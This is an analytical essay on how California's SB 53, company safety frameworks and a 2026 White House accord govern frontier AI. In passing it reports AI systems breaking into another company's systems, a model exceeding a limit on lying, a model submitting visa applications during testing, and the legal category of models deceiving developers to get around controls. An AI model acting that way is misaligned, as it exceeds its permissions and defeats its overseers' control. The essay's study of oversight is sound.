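The Midas Project alleged in 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and did not require those safeguards for that model.

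That reply may be a weaker defence in court than it was in public. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Still, the attorney general would have to prove what the framework required, which is harder when the wording is unclear. The law doesn't oblige the attorney general to answer a complaint, and The Midas Project can't sue for the penalty on its own. It is therefore still unsettled whether vague drafting protects a company.

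Duball reported that plaintiffs in a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face accuse OpenAI of violating a California law on computer access and fraud. They cite SB 53, a separate law, to argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the models acted autonomously.

The law's reporting duty may not have covered the break-in. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophic means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model breaks into another company's systems and does less damage than that, its developer probably has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in this way.

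### Two documents at each company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for regulators and another that goes further. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, describing it as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". The company said its Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

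Two comparisons only partly support the conclusion that the companies make ambitious promises only where no regulator can enforce them.

In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic promised to develop plans for auditing its security programme. It expected the audits to include independent validation of its risk assessments, checks on a sample of its controls, and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. In the compliance framework, it writes that its controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed", and mentions penetration tests and emergency exercises. The newer text has much less detail, so Anthropic could satisfy it with a more modest review. But it is stronger in that it describes testing the company already does, whereas Anthropic could have kept the earlier promise by only developing plans.

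Anthropic also dropped the detailed passage from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. The more ambitious promise thus disappeared from both documents, while a vaguer one remained in the document that regulators read.

OpenAI's Governance Framework, its legal document, is broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in at least one respect. It covers "harmful manipulation", one of four risks that the EU code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI had removed the overlapping category of persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Regulation seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had chosen to drop, although covering a risk is a weaker commitment than OpenAI made in its 2023 framework, which let persuasion risk block a release.

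The most demanding promises are voluntary. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to pause, publish anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports, or have outsiders review them. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the public can't see it. Anthropic's promises to publish Risk Reports, and to delay a model if the company has a clear lead, are in its voluntary policy.

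A promise moved to a voluntary document can still have legal consequences. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic or OpenAI said in its voluntary policy that it used a safeguard when it knew it didn't, the attorney general could bring a case without showing that the policy was the company's official framework. But this rule would not apply to a company that sincerely made a promise and later changed its mind.

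The attorney general could also argue that the voluntary policies are frameworks under SB 53, which defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could answer that the law requires only one framework and that it has identified the one it wrote to comply. Its position has probably improved since it published the second document.

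### Whether liability makes promises vaguer

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make their commitments less specific, because they can be fined for missing a numerical target they chose but gain nothing under the law for choosing a demanding one.

Microsoft's switch from discussing its framework every six months to discussing it yearly, "to align with regulatory obligations", best fits this concern. California and the EU code both require a review at least once every twelve months, so Microsoft appears to have treated the legal minimum as a reason to lower a promise that exceeded it. The motive may have been convenience rather than liability, since one annual review that satisfies every regulator is simpler to run.

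xAI's revision is more troubling because it removed a figure that outsiders could check. Zhu found that in June 2026 the company replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". Under SB 53, another release like that of xAI's coding model in 2025, which exceeded the limit, could have led to a fine. But the new wording, with its references to "systemic risk", follows the vocabulary of the EU's rules, so xAI may simply have adopted a regulator's template.

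Other evidence weighs against liability as the explanation. In September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds. The threshold had described AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, and now says "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Across all the revisions Zhu traced, including those with no changelog, 78% of changed commitments became weaker or disappeared before the law took effect, and 72% did afterwards. If liability were making companies weaken their commitments in general, that share should have risen.

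Liability probably discourages some specific promises, especially those above the legal minimum, but companies were writing vague ones anyway. A higher legal minimum would reduce the problem, because a company can't escape a statutory duty by rewriting its own framework.

### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary pledges. On 29 September 2026, six companies and President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House also calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Mascellino, the companies agreed that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, but committed to them regardless. Trump said AI companies should police themselves.

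The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. They agreed to some on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The table follows the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Point of the accord | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
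| An internal team to check the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The dates are a real improvement, since it will be clear whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the last item is only an aim, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. Each company also writes its own minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess. Studies of voluntary certification in the chemical industry, which had a similar weakness, found no clear benefit. Even with deadlines, the accord remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

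In one respect the task force has asked for more than California does. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). That falls far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force thus wants reports of much smaller incidents than California's narrow definition covers, but it has only a nonbinding accord behind it, whereas California has a penalty.

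Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people think would have happened without it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation but said it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks. The accord may achieve something if a company would not otherwise have hired an auditor, but the public is worse off if it replaces a law that would have required an audit.

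The accord could still acquire some legal force through California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework and how it uses outside assessors. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish such practices. If one of them includes its new auditor in the framework it must follow, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise, which the White House cannot do. The FTC might also act if a company falsely told customers that it had passed an audit. The FTC's chairman helps lead the task force, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

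### Federal proposals to override state laws

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its force depends largely on Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but supporters of overriding state laws have since tried again. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also opposes new federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball said Congress was at an impasse. A federal law could replace California's duties with stronger ones or remove them without replacing them.

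SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The Pentagon, which has already demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on military use, could therefore in principle agree to terms that release a company from part of the state law. If Congress overrode the whole law, the companies' frameworks could stay online unchanged, but California could no longer fine anyone for breaking them.
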